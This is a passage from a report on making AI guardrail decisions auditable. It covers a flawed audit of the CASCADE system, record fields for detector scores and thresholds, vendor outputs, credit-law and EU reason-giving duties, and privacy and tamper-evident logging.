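According to its documentation, CASCADE blocks a text when the combined score reaches a block threshold. Only 24 of the 51 blocks happened that way, all within the first 48 of 5,000 requests. The researchers found the cause in the code. A component that supplies the thresholds supplies different values during an undocumented warm-up period, which lasts 50 requests by default.

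In 13 groups of identical texts, CASCADE's verdict depended on when the text arrived. It blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but only referred them when they appeared again. It also allowed one harmless text early and referred it later.

A check designed for tool output caused the other 27 blocks. CASCADE ran it on the first 100 characters of the input instead, where words such as "password" usually triggered it. Of these 27 texts, 23 were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. In all 27 records, the stated reason was a score below the review threshold, which is a reason to allow a text. An auditor who trusted the stated reason would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

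The researchers also had trouble determining which review threshold had been used. The candidates in the code were 0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49. The deployment files set the threshold to 0.42, but the records suggested it was 0.36. CASCADE moves some similarity scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold, and the researchers found 158 scores at exactly 0.31 and 88 at exactly 0.34, which are 0.05 and 0.02 below 0.36.

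Even knowing the right threshold wasn't enough to check the decisions, because CASCADE compared that threshold with a combined score that it never logged. Of the 1,552 records with the reason "below the review threshold", 1,030 had a logged similarity score of 0.36 or more. The block threshold used after the warm-up is still unknown.

Rerunning parts of the system would not have filled these gaps reliably. The optional language model reviewed 360 groups of identical texts and gave conflicting answers within 23 of them. The rule engine the researchers had tested separately was also a different program from the one inside CASCADE. It flagged 2,216 of the texts, while the one inside flagged 3,707.

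The audit covered one system and was done by the people who built it. But because they had the code, they learned more than an outside auditor would have from the records alone.

### A record for each decision

A service should record the information needed to fill each of these gaps. The table shows a record for x4, the web page with hidden instructions, under the example rule list. The version numbers are invented.

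| Field | Entry for x4 | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector scores | self-harm 0.10, prompt injection 0.90, weapons 0.05, private data 0.85 | A detector may return a different score on a second run |
| Detector versions | self-harm 4.1, prompt injection 7.0, weapons 3.2, private data 5.3 | Two programs with the same name may behave differently |
| Text examined | the whole page, for all four detectors | A check may have run on the wrong text |
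| Thresholds in force | 0.80 for all four; an equal score fires | The code and the settings files may disagree |
| Combiner version | rule list 12 | An edited list may treat the same scores differently |
| Combined score | none, because a rule list doesn't calculate one | Where one exists, a detector's score can't stand in for it |
| Matching rules | 2 (prompt injection), 4 (private data), 5 (otherwise allow) | A lower rule may take over if the deciding rule changes |
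| Deciding rule | 2 | Several rules may lead to the same action |
| Action | block | "Flagged" could mean review or block |
| State read | none | Stored state may explain why identical texts got different verdicts |

The program should record each value when it uses it. For CASCADE, copying thresholds from a settings file afterwards would have recorded the wrong value. Its state field would have held the number of requests seen so far, because that number determined which thresholds applied. In a service with a blacklist, the state field should identify the matching entry and the earlier decision that created it.

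Logging more decisions doesn't make up for a missing field. *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes this point about rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". Checking each rule requires certain fields, and without them the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". CASCADE's 5,000 records each included a reason, but nobody could check from them whether a text had reached the block threshold.

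A human reviewer's decision needs its own record. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a format that keeps the system's original output, the reviewer's output, the reviewer's role and the reasons for the change. Later findings go into linked records and never overwrite the original. If a reviewer releases x4 by mistake, an auditor can see that the detectors had flagged it.

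AI agents add steps between a verdict and its effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action, and calls for an entry for every handoff between agents. For x4, the service should record whether the block took effect before the AI assistant read the page.

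### What each combiner adds to the record

The scores and thresholds are enough to replay a rule list, but other combiners need more information. The table applies each combiner, with its earlier settings, to the same scores for x4. The last column gives the smallest change to a single score that would have changed the verdict.

| Combiner | Verdict on x4 | Additional entries | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
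| Average, cut-off 0.26 | block | weights of 0.25; terms of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.225 and 0.2125; total of 0.475 | prompt-injection score below 0.04 |
| 2-of-4 vote | block | two votes cast, two required | private-data score below 0.80 |
| Stacking, first fitted model, cut-off 0.20 | allow | model version, weights, baseline, terms; risk of 0.07 | weapons score of 0.44 or self-harm score of 0.49 |
| Rule list | block | position of the deciding rule and of any other match | prompt-injection score below 0.80, which leads to redaction |

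The injection and private-data detectors contributed almost equally to the average, but only the injection detector is pivotal. If the private-data score were zero, the average would still be 0.2625, just above the cut-off. An auditor needs both the terms of the average and the cut-off to identify the pivotal detector.

For a vote, it also helps to record the margin, which is the number of votes cast beyond those required (zero here). If the votes are weighted, the record also needs the weights used for that input.

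The stacked model's record reveals a fault in the combiner. The service would have blocked this page if the page had looked somewhat more like a request about weapons, even though the attack has nothing to do with weapons. An engineer can start looking for the cause at the private-data term, which is −1.70. If the fitted model consists of decision trees, the record should also include the baseline and method used to compute any Shapley values.

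For a cascade, the record needs to include the route the input took and the stages that didn't run, so that a reader doesn't mistake a skipped check for one that found nothing.

### What current products return

No product described earlier returns all the fields in the x4 record. The table covers the documented outputs of three guardrail products, the NEXUS research system and SpamAssassin.

| System | What it returns | What an auditor has to find elsewhere |
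|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | a score and flag for each category, and an overall flag | thresholds and the exact model version |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | a confidence level and strength for each content filter, and the guardrail version | filters that found nothing, unless the customer requests the full output |
| Google's Model Armor | a match state for each filter and for the whole prompt | whether one match was enough |
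| NEXUS | the action, a summary of the reasons, violations, a risk score and timing | thresholds and component versions |
| SpamAssassin's default header | the total, the cut-off, the matching rules and the software version | the points for each rule |

Amazon's output comes closest for a single product, but a service that adds its own detectors must then combine their results with the product's verdict, and no vendor can log that step. The service has to keep its own record and store the vendor's output as one entry in it.

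Hossain and colleagues also include a plan identifier in each NEXUS output, so an auditor can match the decision to the plan even though the thresholds are missing.

General-purpose logs leave similar gaps. Solozobov reviewed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for applying access rules, came closest to providing a full record. Its logs record the input, the result and the policy version, but not details of any contributing machine-learning model or whether a person overrode the result.

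Solozobov's format has a field for how several sources were combined, such as by voting, weighting or overriding. It can also store each detector's output as an input to the decision. However, the standard fields identify the active configuration by a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from data. An auditor can use the hash to check that a saved settings file is the right one, but can't read the thresholds from the hash, so the service has to keep every old settings file.

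*Brain API* (2026) tests how much a fuller record helps, using a system that chooses among several possible actions for an AI agent and checks each against a policy. An auditor could answer all six of the paper's questions from the system's records, but only two from an ordinary log of one proposal and one verdict. The other four concerned the alternatives, the choice among them and whether the decision could be reproduced. Using the records alone, the researchers reproduced all ten decisions they tested. The test was small, and the researchers who designed the record also chose the questions, but it shows that decisions can be replayed without the original system.

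Some fields matter only in a particular industry. *ClinGuard* (2026), which covers AI agents that coordinate medical care, records the version of the treatment pathway, the clauses that applied, and the evidence behind a proposal. An AI service could store the version of its content policy, because a detector's output may be correct under one version and wrong under the next.

### Reasons for people refused credit

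For decades, credit law has required lenders to give short explanations of complicated decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, requires a US lender that rejects an application to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" or didn't meet internal standards isn't enough. By the same reasoning, "our safety system flagged your message" would not be an adequate reason.

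The bureau's official comments, in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, explain where the reasons must come from. Each type of decision has a counterpart among the combiners:

| How the lender decided | Reasons it must give | Similar combiner |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, such as bankruptcy, led to automatic denial | that factor | rule list |
| The applicant's total score was too low | the main factors in the score | weighted sum or stacking |
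| The applicant passed the scoring stage but failed a human assessment | factors from the human assessment | cascade |
| The score was in a grey area, and a human assessment led to denial | factors from both | cascade with a review band |

A lender that uses an automatic rule can read the reason from the record. If the lender uses a total score instead, it has to choose a method for ranking the factors, and the comments allow more than one. It can compare each part of the applicant's score with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed.

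The choice of method can completely change the reasons given for a decision. Suppose the example service averages its detectors' scores and uses a cut-off of 0.26. It blocks the moderators' handbook, x3, while the knife question, x6, narrowly passes with an average of 0.25. The table shows the results of both methods for the handbook, with high scores treated as bad.

| Detector | Handbook's score | Excess over the average of all six inputs | Excess over x6 |
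|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Self-harm | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Prompt injection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Private data | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

A notice with two reasons would list weapons and prompt injection under one method, but self-harm and private data under the other. According to the comments, a notice must not leave out a principal reason, though more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Here the most honest notice would list all four. The handbook's author still couldn't tell from it what to change, because no single detector caused the block.

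The comments require lenders to disclose the actual factor that counted against someone, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. Lenders don't have to explain why the factor counted. Reason codes (short standard phrases such as "length of residence") can therefore be accurate without being very informative. A guardrail could use similar codes, with one for each detector or group of detectors.

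Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons that describe the factors they actually used, although the bureau withdrew two pieces of guidance on AI in lending on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The first, from 2022, said that lenders could not use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The second, a circular published in the Federal Register by CFPB (2024), addressed lenders that choose from a standard checklist when none of its reasons fits. A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 changed other parts of Regulation B, and none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns these notices.

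From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A customer who is refused a loan or account will be able to see all the data that the AI used and correct any errors. A bank that logs only the final score can't meet that requirement.

### European duties and chatbot refusals

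In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services, which store information for their users, since February 2024. A hosting service owes a user a statement of reasons when it restricts content or an account because the user's material is illegal or breaks its terms. The duty covers removing or hiding content, stopping payments, and suspending the service or the account. The statement must include:

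- the restriction, with its duration and territorial scope where relevant
- the facts behind the decision
- any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the service relied on
- the user's options for challenging the decision

A service that can't tell which detector caused a block will struggle to identify the facts and the contract term, even though the Article doesn't require it to name the detector or publish its score. If the example service removed a user's public post because two detectors fired, it would need to know whether the post broke the rule on private data, the rule on prompt injection, or both.

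Article 17 probably doesn't apply when a chatbot declines to answer a question, because the refusal usually doesn't remove or hide anything the user stored. A user could argue that repeated refusals suspend part of the service, but that is a less natural reading. Article 17 is much more likely to apply if a company removes a chatbot that a user has published on its platform. It may also apply if a company that hosts users' material closes an account because of flagged messages.

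Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Articles 19 and 26(6) require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Solozobov describes the logs as tamper-resistant, but Article 12 doesn't use that term. It also doesn't list detector scores or thresholds, so a service could log events without making its verdicts attributable.

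These duties provide evidence for companies and regulators, but don't entitle users to reasons. Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions that significantly affect them. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or filter job applications are usually high-risk, but refusing a request doesn't by itself make an ordinary chatbot high-risk.

Under the original timetable, the logging duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Companies therefore need to check which date currently applies to their type of system.

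The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people further rights when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An automated refusal of insurance might have such effects, but a refusal to write a poem doesn't.

None of the specific duties above clearly requires a service to give reasons for an ordinary chatbot refusal, but it may still want to. Someone who asks about a hunting knife and learns that the weapons detector caused the block can rephrase the question or file a useful appeal. Recording which detector caused the block also lets support staff correct a mistake without guessing which one to investigate.

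### Privacy, storage and tampering

Replaying the combiner requires only the detectors' outputs and the settings, so a record can be complete without the user's message. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen. The filter logs decisions and actions but no raw text or speech. Without the original content, however, nobody can later judge whether a detector was right. A service can reduce this problem by storing messages separately and deleting them sooner than the scores, for example when the period for appeals ends.

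Scores can be sensitive too. A self-harm score of 0.85 next to a person's name may reveal something about their health. The service should therefore use a pseudonym in the record and restrict access to the list that connects pseudonyms to people.

Solozobov recommends replacing personal information with hashes, which let an auditor who has the original text confirm that it matches the record. But a hash offers little protection for information that is easy to guess. For example, a computer can hash each of the ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers until it finds a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the service stores the key apart from the records.

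Storage is a smaller problem if the record contains only scores and settings. At one kilobyte per decision, a million messages a day would produce about 180 gigabytes in six months, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. Adding 20 kilobytes of message text and written reasoning to each record would raise the total to nearly four terabytes.

To save space, Solozobov suggests full records for high-stakes decisions, shorter ones for inputs that cross a threshold, and minimal ones for everything else. The minimal record has ten required fields, including the time and the output, but no detector scores. Under that scheme, x5, the veiled request for self-harm methods, would get a minimal record because it crossed no threshold. An auditor could see that the service had allowed it, but not that the self-harm detector had returned 0.70. A better scheme would keep the scores for every message and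 save space by storing less of the text.

A record is weak evidence if someone can alter it unnoticed. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which makes changes detectable. If an employee edited the injection score for x4, the hash of that entry would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. However, *PerceptFence* notes that its check accepts a log whose last entries are missing, and even an empty log. A service can detect such deletions by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to a separate system that the same employee can't change.

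Detailed explanations can also help people evade the detectors, so a service may reasonably tell users what type of problem it found but share exact scores and thresholds only with auditors.
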